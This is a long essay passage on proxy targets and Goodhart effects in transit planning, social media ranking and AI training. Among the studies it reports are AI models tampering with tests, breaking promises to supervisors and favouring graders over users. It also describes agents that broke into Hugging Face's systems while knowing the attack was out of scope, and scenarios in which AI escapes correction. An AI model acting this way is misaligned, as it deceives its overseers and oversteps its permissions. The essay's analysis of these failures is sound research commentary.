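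Scott acknowledged the early commercial success and used the story largely as a parable about states that simplify what they govern. The story is most accurate about what villagers lost. Timber yields were high for a long time, but losses were heavy on unsuitable sites. A forester who now wants mixed woodland has to plant trees that will mature long after she retires, and manage the existing spruce in the meantime.

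### What the alternatives lose

A target can favour one future without anyone forbidding the others. In the invented town, the council never ruled out a southern line, but the people likely to use it went to live in the north. With 2,800 commuters left in the south, the line would now be a worse investment than at the start.

If the council proposes moving buses south, northern residents who bought homes because of the fast line will come to the meeting, but most of the people who would have argued for the move won't. They would have lived in the southern flats, but are instead scattered across the region and don't know they have missed anything. A city that turns down a block of flats because of a junction faces the same imbalance, because the neighbours can vote there and most of the would-be tenants live somewhere else.

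Evidence about the alternatives disappears too. Nobody in Arthur's example learns that B would have yielded 38, because B has no users to report it. A traffic count cannot include the journeys people would have made on a bus lane the city did not build. Even the careful reconstruction of the London rail network's growth leaves out lines and stations that closed before 2011. Recommendation systems learn mostly from reactions to what they have already shown, so they have little data on what they have not.

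Officials who later compare the options in good faith will therefore find plenty of figures for the existing system and almost none for the others. To get the missing figures, the council would have to run a trial service in the south for long enough that people could move house or change jobs because of it. That might take ten years, and the current survey results would make even a one-year trial hard to justify.

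## What changes when AI systems do the optimising

An AI system could supply some of the council's missing figures by simulating thousands of networks that nobody has built. The council would then have to decide whether to trust the network the system recommended. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) describes developers who have built a generally intelligent AI system and want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. They think they have made it safe but are not certain. They run it on data from an invented city, then from stranger ones. Each time, the designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The developers must then decide whether to use it for the real city.

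Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends on how far the system models people. They distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection, from procedures for finding those preferences, such as asking a panel to approve or reject a design. Approval is a proxy, because reviewers have limited time and information. A bus plan could put every home near a stop, with only a note in an appendix that half the buses come once an hour and miss their connections. Reviewers might approve this plan even though passengers would hate it. If plans like that are easier to produce than good ones, a system that searches for plans that win approval will tend to find them.

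### When approval stops being a check

Suppose half the transit designs an AI system produces are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If the system has no model of the reviewers, then out of 100 designs they will approve 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose another system produces the same mix but uses a model of the reviewers to adjust every design until they will accept it. The reviewers are as careful as before, but they approve all 100 designs, so an approved design has a 50% chance of being good, the same as one nobody reviewed.

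Kumar and Garrabrant call this losing an "independent audit" and compare it to teaching to the test. A milder version of the problem remains even if the system has no model of people. When reviewers reject a flawed design, the developers change the system and try again, and each round favours systems whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between rounds, not throughout the system's own search.

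They admit that it is hard to see how a system could design transport for people without modelling people. Readers pressed this point in replies to the post. One argued that, to be useful, a system needs a great deal of information about what people want, and that any system with that much information in effect has a model of people. Developers who avoided such models would fall behind those who used them.

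Another reader rejected the distinction between real and modelled preferences because "real" preferences are also an abstraction that people construct. This reader granted that transit is an unusually easy case, since reliability and travel time define a good network regardless of what reviewers think. That seems to overstate how easy transit is. Even if both of Greensboro's concepts had run on time, residents would still have had to choose between access to jobs and coverage. An audit based on travel time wouldn't depend on reviewers' approval, but using it would mean making that choice for residents.

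A third objection was to the post's claim that a system that models people well is close to one that manipulates them. The reader asked whether a police analyst who predicts which crimes detectives will solve is close to committing the perfect crime. The objection is fair for a system that only predicts. But Kumar and Garrabrant's transit designer also searches for designs that score well on the prediction, and this search makes approval uninformative.

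### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies already use systems that choose what to show people by predicting their reactions. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) estimates that users of Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day, while each user reads a few hundred. The platform's broad aim of keeping people entertained does not determine which post to show next, so engineers replace it with reactions they can count.

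In April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested which tweets this selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

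The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
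| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed, so it succeeded by that measure. Users slightly preferred its selection overall, and it left them a little happier as well as angrier. But when it came to political tweets, they said they wanted the algorithm's selection less than the chronological one. The accounts they chose to follow cannot explain this, because the chronological tweets came from those accounts.

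Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The result was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A ranking that gave people more of what they asked for might therefore reduce their contact with opposing views. The researchers could not tell whether users would have welcomed civil posts from their opponents, because they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and half of those had already been picked for engagement.

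The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also captures only one moment and cannot show lasting changes in attitudes. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on people's political hostility after up to three months, but that experiment could not detect whether ranking changes what people choose to post.

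A later audit points to a possible cause. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users in autumn 2024. They asked users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed. Their correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

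People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less closely, and those Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so users who argue with posts they dislike may be training the algorithm to show them more of the same. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this causal link, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded.

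In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit call a system *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals and *socially aligned* if it pursues society's, counting everyone it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation system that maximises engagement and increases political polarisation, which its operator ignores. Better engineering would not fix this, because the system already does what its operator wants.

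### When the grader becomes the target

Direct alignment can also fail during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many attempts at a task, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task, but it could instead learn to produce whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good work, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

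Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a compact style of Python code and users preferred a longer one. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote programs. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the two copies used the compact style, the measure is

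R₁ − R₂.

If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users' preference would have a negative gap. The documents had to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it.

The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. For each of 14 coding tests, they converted each rate r to its log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), before subtracting, and then averaged the results. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to about 92%. The gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership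 and European law against one another.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The new documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
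|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded task completion therefore changed little, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model far more honest. That honesty would be unreliable in a setting where the model had learned to expect a different reward. A second test, in which a model had to decide whether to falsify reports to regulators, had similar results.

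Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to tamper with the tests. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 points for Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

All the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Two of the four main coding tests gave mixed results. The researchers did not check broadly whether the invented documents had changed the models in other ways. They did consider whether later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, but concluded that this could not adequately explain the trend.

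The experiment makes Kumar and Garrabrant's advice harder to follow. The developers in their example could decide not to build a model of the reviewers into the transit designer. But if training against a grader teaches a system to track what graders reward, the designer may learn such a model anyway. The reviewers would then be judging its work by the standards it had learned to satisfy.

### Old problems and new ones

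People delegated work to others whose goals differed from their own long before computers existed. Korinek and Balwit trace the practice from hunter-gatherers to religious bodies, governments and companies. No Child Left Behind narrowed American teaching without any machine learning, and California's engineers widened roads to meet a standard they could calculate by hand.

Machine learning changes optimisation partly by searching far more options. A head teacher might think of five ways to raise a test score, while a learning system can try millions of variations and keep whatever raises it. The system is therefore more likely to find the rare option that scores much higher than it should, including options its designers would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

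AI systems also optimise faster and on a larger scale. The American school districts reported changes made over five years. A feed algorithm makes a new selection whenever someone opens the app, and one change to its formula can reach every user at once. A measure can therefore do damage before anyone has surveyed its effects. Mistakes can also be reversed faster, since a company can restore an old ranking formula in an afternoon, far less time than a city needs to move a railway.

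People inside an institution also limit what a bad target can do. American teachers under pressure from tests still kept most of their science and social studies lessons, many of them presumably because they thought the lessons worthwhile. A ranking algorithm does not protect anything its formula omits. Language models are less clear-cut, because they learn from human writing and may have picked up other standards of conduct along with the ability to do the task.

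### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks these differences could eventually change the direction of a whole society. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob to work out whether he should. A campaigner can try many messages on Bob and keep the ones that work. No quick result shows whether Bob has chosen well, so trial and error helps much less with improving Bob's judgement. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them to live well.

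Christiano argues that institutions already find measurable goals easier to pursue than other goals, and that machine learning widens the gap because it is very good at trial and error. Companies, police forces and legislators therefore get better at raising profits, reducing complaints and appearing to solve problems, eventually by manipulation and concealment. People repair the measures for a while, but at some point the systems become too complicated to repair without machine learning, which brings in another easily measured goal. Christiano expects no clear moment when everybody agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer.

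The Twitter audit supports the first step. The second is more doubtful, because AI has also made some hard-to-measure things easier to measure. Milli and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to label the emotions and hostility in tweets, and its labels led to broadly the same findings as the readers' own judgements. Epstein and colleagues could label 19 values in people's feeds. A platform could use such labels in its ranking, so the gap between countable and uncountable goals does not have to keep widening, although the labels would then become targets themselves, with the usual risks.

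One critic of the essay doubted that people would keep optimising a bad measure for long. George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving optimisation problems in the 1940s, once used a computer to plan his own diet. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar as an option, and the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to common sense. The critic thought people usually discover the limits of a new method in this way, without much harm, and saw no sign by the end of the 2010s that machine learning was different.

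Others replied that Dantzig could read the menu before he ate anything. When a system acts directly on the world, people can't check its output first, and its mistakes may be less obvious than 500 gallons of vinegar. Engagement ranking supports this reply more than it supports the criticism. Platforms had used it for years before Milli and colleagues measured the difference between what it promoted and what users wanted, which required a purpose-built browser extension.

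The last step, in which correction fails, drew the most serious objection. Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, called the intermediate stage unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like the maximisation of clicks. If they had already lost that power, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore considered a long, ambiguous decline unlikely.

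Christiano agreed that the period he had described could be short. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the essay describes how failure would happen if it did. He focused on the early stage because he thought it was the last point at which people could still act. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that once a society has delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, it has no other way of getting that work done, and the system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. This would lock society in much more firmly than a railway line or a zoning rule does.

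Shulman's objection also assumes that those who control the aligned AI want to undo the damage. Platforms can already give more weight to what users say they want, and some do. But Milli and colleagues point out that companies that depend on advertising have a reason not to if users would then spend less time on the site. These companies would still have that reason if they had better AI.

### Institutions that need people less

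*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if developers learned to align each AI system with its designers' intentions. Voting and consumer choice visibly help people keep institutions working for them, but the paper argues that institutions' less visible dependence on people matters more. Companies have to attract workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Even harmful ideologies have had to leave enough people alive and willing to spread them.

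If AI systems did most of the work, wages would no longer be households' main source of income. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

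GDP could keep rising in both cases. It has been a tolerable proxy for human welfare partly because producing more goods meant paying people, who then spent the money on things they wanted. If the economy grew without workers, GDP could rise without making people better off.

The claim that institutions serve people because they need them has some historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who linked the growth of more inclusive states to rulers' reliance on their subjects for taxes and armies. Saudi Arabia and Norway, which both have vast oil revenues, offer a rough comparison. Saudi Arabia has no income tax on wages and no elected national legislature. Norway is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens. Pensioners are harder to explain this way, since rich democracies spend heavily on people who no longer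 work. Pensioners and their children vote, which suggests that formal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other people's labour is still in demand.

The argument also assumes that AI will replace human work almost everywhere, rather than only in particular tasks, as weaving machines and calculators did. A sustained fall in labour's share of income would be evidence for this. Rising wages would be only weak evidence against it, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete.

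Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competition will make restraint difficult because a company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will be slower than rivals that do not. A law can solve that problem by binding every company at once, as California's did for its cities. But they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence such laws and public opinion. They describe the economy, culture and the state as failing together, each weakening the others' ability to correct it.

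Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that all the feedback in this account pushes in the same direction. People in it lose their jobs and influence without putting up meaningful opposition. Jedlička considers this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. He expects strikes, political movements and perhaps serious conflict, and he thinks they could begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they believe is coming. Even a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. He uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social break caused by the expectation of very powerful AI.

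This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unnoticed, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, and Jedlička does not claim that it guarantees one. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think it may come too late, because a strike works only while employers need workers and a tax revolt works only while the government needs their taxes. If Jedlička is right that people will react early, they will still have that leverage. His historical examples cannot settle whether people will react in time, because institutions went on needing people in all of them.

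### Narrower systems or better judgement

The economist Daron Acemoglu's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (October 2026) blames several recent AI failures on the targets used in training. It discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning log that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. Anthropic attributed its own models' break-ins to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task.

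Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. He thinks the trouble is "distorted intelligence". Developers use reinforcement learning to push models towards user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores, and the models flatter and cheat as a result. Developers also keep adjusting one large model for coding, law and mathematics in turn. He suspects each round distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere, although he says nobody can know for sure. He recommends confining models to clearly defined domains and judging them by simpler metrics that are harder to game.

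The experiment by Højmark and colleagues gives his suspicion some support. Training that led models to tamper with tests also made them more responsive to a grader's preferences in coding style, which are unrelated to tampering. But both behaviours involved code, so the experiment does not show that training in mathematics worsens a model's legal work.

His own comparison with social media shows a problem with his remedy. Twitter's ranking algorithm was about as narrow as a system can be, with one clearly defined job, and it still promoted political posts that users did not want. Confining a system to one domain limits the damage it can do, since a feed algorithm cannot break into another company's servers, but its target can still be a bad one. A simpler metric may be harder to cheat, but it usually leaves out more, and by the theorem on omitted values a strong optimiser will tend to sacrifice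 whatever is left out.

The opposing view is that capable models make narrow metrics unnecessary. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit objectives usually miss something people care about, which is why many researchers prefer to let a system work out what people mean. A model that understood a council's aims could point out that the council's formula ignored the outskirts, or it could weigh travel time, coverage and cost case by case, as a good planner would. One participant in the debate over Christiano's essay expected models to eventually do what people mean and not just what they measure, though he thought this was the most likely of the hoped-for advances to fail.

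Models already understand a good deal of what people want, as the labelling of tweets shows, but this evidently doesn't ensure that they act on it. In one example that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leaders regarded any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that it could not otherwise pass the tests the grader would run, and broke its promise. The agent that attacked Hugging Face had also recognised that it was exceeding its instructions. A more capable model might understand its instructions better and still not follow them, if its training had rewarded something else.

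Acemoglu's advice is therefore most convincing for work whose results people can check, such as a calculation or a search for legal precedents. It is less useful to a city planning its buses, where choosing a simple metric would settle the choice between ridership and coverage without any discussion. A system with broader judgement could consider both, but reviewers would then find it hardest to tell whether its plan was good or merely persuasive.

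## Ways to limit the harm, and the case for a single target

A council usually needs some measure to plan by, whether people or machines do the planning. It can limit the damage by controlling how long and how hard anyone pursues that measure. But most proposals for doing so require some knowledge of the values the measure leaves out.

### Changing the measure along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the proxy at regular intervals. At each review, the people in charge work out the *sensitivity* of every feature *i*:

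sensitivity = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

A feature's sensitivity is the true utility gained from slightly more of it, divided by the budget that increase uses. The optimiser then pursues the most sensitive features until the next review.

Suppose the society that values happiness plus beauty has pursued happiness as far as (4, 2). A little more happiness now uses four times as much of the budget as the same amount of beauty, so beauty is four times as sensitive. If the government makes beauty the proxy, true value rises from 6 to its maximum of about 6.64. But if the next review comes too late, the optimiser will continue to (2, 4), where true value is back at 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the optimiser to change the world slowly enough for people to react.

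They also assume that the optimiser cuts an omitted feature only to free resources for the proxy. A school fits this assumption if it replaces art lessons with reading lessons, but not if it drives out its art teachers without improving anyone's reading. Without the assumption, an optimiser could destroy any amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the safest course would be never to start it.

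Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the information this method needs. Any feature may have to enter the proxy at some stage, so the government must be able to measure them all. It must also measure true utility to calculate sensitivities.

A rougher version of the method doesn't require people to put a number on everything they value. Townspeople who could never do that for art may still agree that a school with one art lesson a month needs another more than it needs extra arithmetic. But they have to review the measure often enough for their judgement to matter. California took some forty years to remove level of service from its environmental reviews. Manheim recommends setting review dates in advance and deciding which warning signs to look for. A company that rewards sales, for example, could check whether customers come back.

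### Stopping when things get worse

Neth also considers "chill optimization", in which officials pursue the best proxy they have, stop if true value starts to fall, and look for a better proxy before they continue. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. The approach may not lead to the best outcome, or even to an improvement, since true value could fall from the start. Neth finds it plausible for public policy, although laws and institutions may require officials to keep pursuing the same proxy.

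*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a way to decide when to stop training without observing the true reward. The designers first estimate the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. At 0° the two rank all behaviours the same way, and at 90° they are unrelated. As training continues, the agent runs into limits and has to change its behaviour more for each further gain in the proxy. The designers stop training when the gain per unit of change falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30°, that is half the maximum.

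In tests on small simulated worlds, true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops training when any true reward that the angle allows could fall, so it stops many agents that would have gone on improving. If the designers underestimate the angle, the result can be as bad as never stopping.

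Nobody knows the angle between test scores and a good education, but the reasoning behind the rule suggests a rough warning sign for public bodies. If each extra point on the test requires a bigger change to the timetable than the last, the school is probably entering the range where the score is least reliable.

Judging by results is harder when they take time to appear. Houston's transit agency, METRO, replaced its bus network on 16 August 2015. After a month, local bus ridership had fallen by just under 4%, according to Streetsblog's *How Is Houston's Big Bus Network Redesign Working Out* (2015). By November it was 4% higher than a year earlier, according to Streetsblog's *Ridership on the Upswing After Houston's Bus Network Redesign* (2016). An official told to stop as soon as ridership fell would have brought back the old network in October.

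The cause of the early fall was unclear too. New rail lines had taken passengers from the buses, METRO had cut bus routes that competed with rail, and falling petrol prices may have hurt Houston's economy.

Waiting longer does not solve this problem. Human Transit's *Our Bus Network Redesigns Are Increasing Ridership* (2025) explains that planners can most confidently attribute a change to a new network just after it opens, before much else has happened. But some benefits take years, because people have to move house and developers have to build. Even early results can be hard to attribute, since Alexandria, Virginia, abolished fares on the day its new network opened, and San Jose's network opened a month before the pandemic.

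A comparison group helps show how much of a gain is due to a change in policy. In Monterey County, California, ridership per unit of service rose by 25% in two years after a redesign by Jarrett Walker's firm. Human Transit's *Monterey-Salinas* (2025) puts the rise in similar American systems at 15%, so probably much of the growth would have happened anyway. Monterey had also made transfers free, which may account for some of the rest.

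### Staying close to current practice

People usually trust a proxy because it has tracked the goal under familiar conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this idea to define *reward hacking*. The definition starts with a *base policy*, such as the way people normally drive, and requires the proxy to correlate with true reward in the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking then means optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy gives.

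In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the researchers optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while the cars behind them could not get on. Human drivers almost never do this, so no one could have predicted it from the correlation in ordinary traffic.

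The remedy is to penalise the optimiser for moving away from the base policy. Let ΔP and ΔR be the improvements in the proxy and in true reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations. Let r be their correlation under the base policy, and let D measure how much more often the new policy reaches situations and takes actions that used to be rare. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔR ≥ (1/r) × (ΔP − √((1 − r²)D)).

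Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 0.8 standard deviations. If D is 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.25. If the optimiser moves further away to get the same improvement, so that D is 4, the formula allows true reward to fall by as much as 0.5.

The table gives the true reward in four simulated tasks, where higher is better. The "with penalty" column shows results for the kind of penalty that the theorem supports.

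| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward optimised directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

In every case, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty did better. For the chatbot, the researchers used a larger automated grader as the "true" reward. They did not optimise it directly because they found that a model could learn to exploit it too.

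The insulin task shows why the choice of distance measure matters. Its proxy put heavy weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each moment made decisions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The penalty therefore has to compare the situations a policy leads to as well as its individual decisions. Similarly, a school that cuts ten minutes of art each year stays close to the previous year's timetable, but may eventually teach no art.

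These results make the method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the researchers tried several strengths of penalty and reported the best, judged by a true reward that designers normally cannot see. To calculate the right strength from the theorem, designers need to know r, which requires measuring the true reward at least under existing conditions.

The method also depends on having a decent starting point. In the pandemic task, the penalty prevented a disaster but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. A bus agency that stayed close to the old network in Des Moines would have kept most of that network's waste. The theorem does not apply to anything the base policy never does, so it cannot help a city decide whether to build its first metro.

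### More measures and guaranteed minimums

A school board worried about art could start counting hours of art teaching. Manheim thinks even a crude measure like this is worth adding, because schools would then find it harder to drop art altogether. Several measures are also harder to game than one, since they tend to reward different behaviour. But people with many targets may not know which to aim for, so the targets motivate them less, and the board will find it harder to predict how people might exploit the combination.

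Adding measures does not help values that nobody can measure. The theorem on omitted values applies to a proxy with fifty features as well as to a proxy with one, as long as it still omits a value. Neth makes the same point about the sets of proxies that machine-learning researchers sometimes use.

Another option is to protect whatever the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an optimiser keeps every omitted feature at its present level, and the proxy weighs the remaining features correctly, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. In the two-value society, freezing beauty at 3 and pursuing happiness gives a true value of 6.58, very close to the maximum. Freezing beauty at 2 gives only 6, because it locks in past neglect of beauty. The optimiser would also need a complete list of what to protect, which they expect to be long and largely unknown.

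Minimums and limits can become targets. Manheim cites an example from the safety researcher Steven Shorrock. After regulators capped airline crews' duty hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could, and some crews may now be more overworked than before. Targets can also make people complacent. Under some climate agreements, countries that had met unambitious emissions targets had no reason to cut further, and could transfer their spare credits to countries that had missed theirs.

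Manheim discusses several ways to make gaming harder. Managers can keep a measure secret, choose its weights after the work is done or set them at random, but people may then feel the system is unfair. Having colleagues judge the work can catch carelessness that a simple count would reward, but it also encourages flattery. In some cases Manheim would drop measurement altogether, citing research by Imran Rasul and colleagues in which civil servants did better with more autonomy. Dropping the measure also takes away figures that parents and voters use to hold officials to account.

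### Asking a board to divide the budget

Walker asks transit boards to divide their budgets between ridership and coverage. In an example from Human Transit, a board assigns 60% of its service to ridership and 40% to coverage. Planners can then design each part for its own goal. TransitCenter's *Untangling Transit* describes how Walker's firm prepares for this decision by holding several sessions for the board and other interested groups, including an all-day workshop.

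The split also makes coverage a constraint. If a board reserves 20% of the budget for coverage, planners cannot move that money to busy streets without another board vote.

Houston is a well-documented example. Its transit agency had been spending about 55% of its budget on ridership and 45% on coverage, according to Streetsblog's *RTD's Board Told What It Takes to Increase Ridership*. The board decided to aim for 80% and 20%, which meant moving a quarter of the budget from coverage to ridership. Walker recalled that the public hearings were "horrible" and ran past midnight, night after night. Critics said that poor residents in the north-east of the city were losing too much service. The Texas Tribune (2016) reports that the board responded by adding 4%, or about $12 million, to the budget for local routes.

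In the first half of 2016, the agency recorded 42.5 million boardings on buses and trains, up 7.5% from 39.5 million a year earlier. Its goal was a 20% rise after two years. Streetsblog's *A Year After Houston's Bus Network Redesign, Ridership Is Up* (2016) adds that light-rail ridership rose by 14% while total weekday ridership rose by only 3%. New rail lines had recently opened, so the bus redesign does not explain the whole increase.

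The loss of coverage appears small among existing riders. NACTO's *METRO Bus Network Redesign, Houston* reports that fewer than 0.5% of them ended up more than a quarter of a mile from service. This figure excludes residents who lost a bus they had not yet needed, and they are among the people a coverage goal is supposed to protect.

Akron, Ohio, avoided much of this conflict. A 2020 strategic plan called for concentrating fixed routes on the busiest corridors and on places where transit is essential, according to slides from the local transit agency, METRO RTA (2023). The board approved the new network unanimously in March 2023. Landman, writing for Walker's firm, reports that a typical resident near a bus route can reach over 54% more jobs in 45 minutes, and that about 1% more people live a short walk from a stop. In a press release, METRO RTA (2024) reported 23% more ridership in 2024.

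Suffolk County, on Long Island, gave up some coverage for more frequent service when it launched a new bus network in October 2023. Human Transit's *Long Island, NY* reports that ridership had risen about 39% by July 2025. But the county had also increased service by 30%, so ridership per unit of service rose by only about 7%. Much of this evidence comes from the firm that designed the networks or the agencies that run them, and both have an interest in the networks' success.

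A board also has to be willing to make the choice. Denver's 15 board members are elected by district, and Walker told officials there that each member tends to ask whether their own area is getting its share. Every district then gets a little service, and the agency ends up with a coverage network without having decided to build one. Even a willing board can choose only among the goals it is given, and a split between ridership and coverage doesn't account for whether passengers feel safe at night.

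### The case against many goals

Works in Progress' *The everything theory of mass transit* (2026) argues that American transit fails because governments ask it to do too much. When Boston extended its Green Line, a light-rail route, it added a three-kilometre, $20 million path for cyclists and pedestrians after 13 people asked for one at a community meeting. Governments also require transit projects to buy American materials, create union jobs, commission public art and consult residents at length. Each requirement has some merit, but the money and time could have gone towards running more buses for passengers, who are poorer than the average American.

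Electric buses are the article's most detailed example. Austin paid $917,000 for each one, compared with $535,000 for a diesel bus. Miami-Dade County bought 75, but only about six run on a typical day. Buses produce less than 1% of American transport emissions, so replacing them can do little to reduce the total. According to the article's calculations, the money for electrifying one bus would pay for about 2,300 more hours of service, which would carry at least 30,000 more passengers.

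That passenger figure looks too high because it assumes that an extra hour of service attracts as many people as an average hour does now. But the article also reports that a 1% increase in frequency raises ridership by about 0.5%, which would make the gain nearer 16,000, still a good deal of travel for the money.

The article traces the long list of goals to the 1960s, when governments began taking over failing private transit companies. Most taxpayers drove, so agencies had to justify their subsidies by what they did for people who never took the bus. This suggests that reformers who make an agency focus only on its passengers could lose it some funding, if drivers vote for transit because they want cleaner air and less traffic.

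Yglesias thinks a long list of goals leaves agencies with no principled way to refuse anything. During construction of New York's Second Avenue subway, the city's parks department charged the transit authority $11 million for using part of a playground. Boston planned large, custom-built stations for the Green Line extension, although many passengers already used the line's very plain ones. He argues that projects like these become unaffordable through many small decisions, because nobody has to show that each expense will attract passengers.

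He also expects a clear mandate to make agencies more competent over time. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, could ask whether replacing the café car on its busiest trains with another passenger car would increase ridership. He likes the café car and accepts that removing it might put people off, but he complains that Amtrak has no reason to find out. An agency with a ridership mandate would ask such questions, learn which guesses were right and improve with practice.

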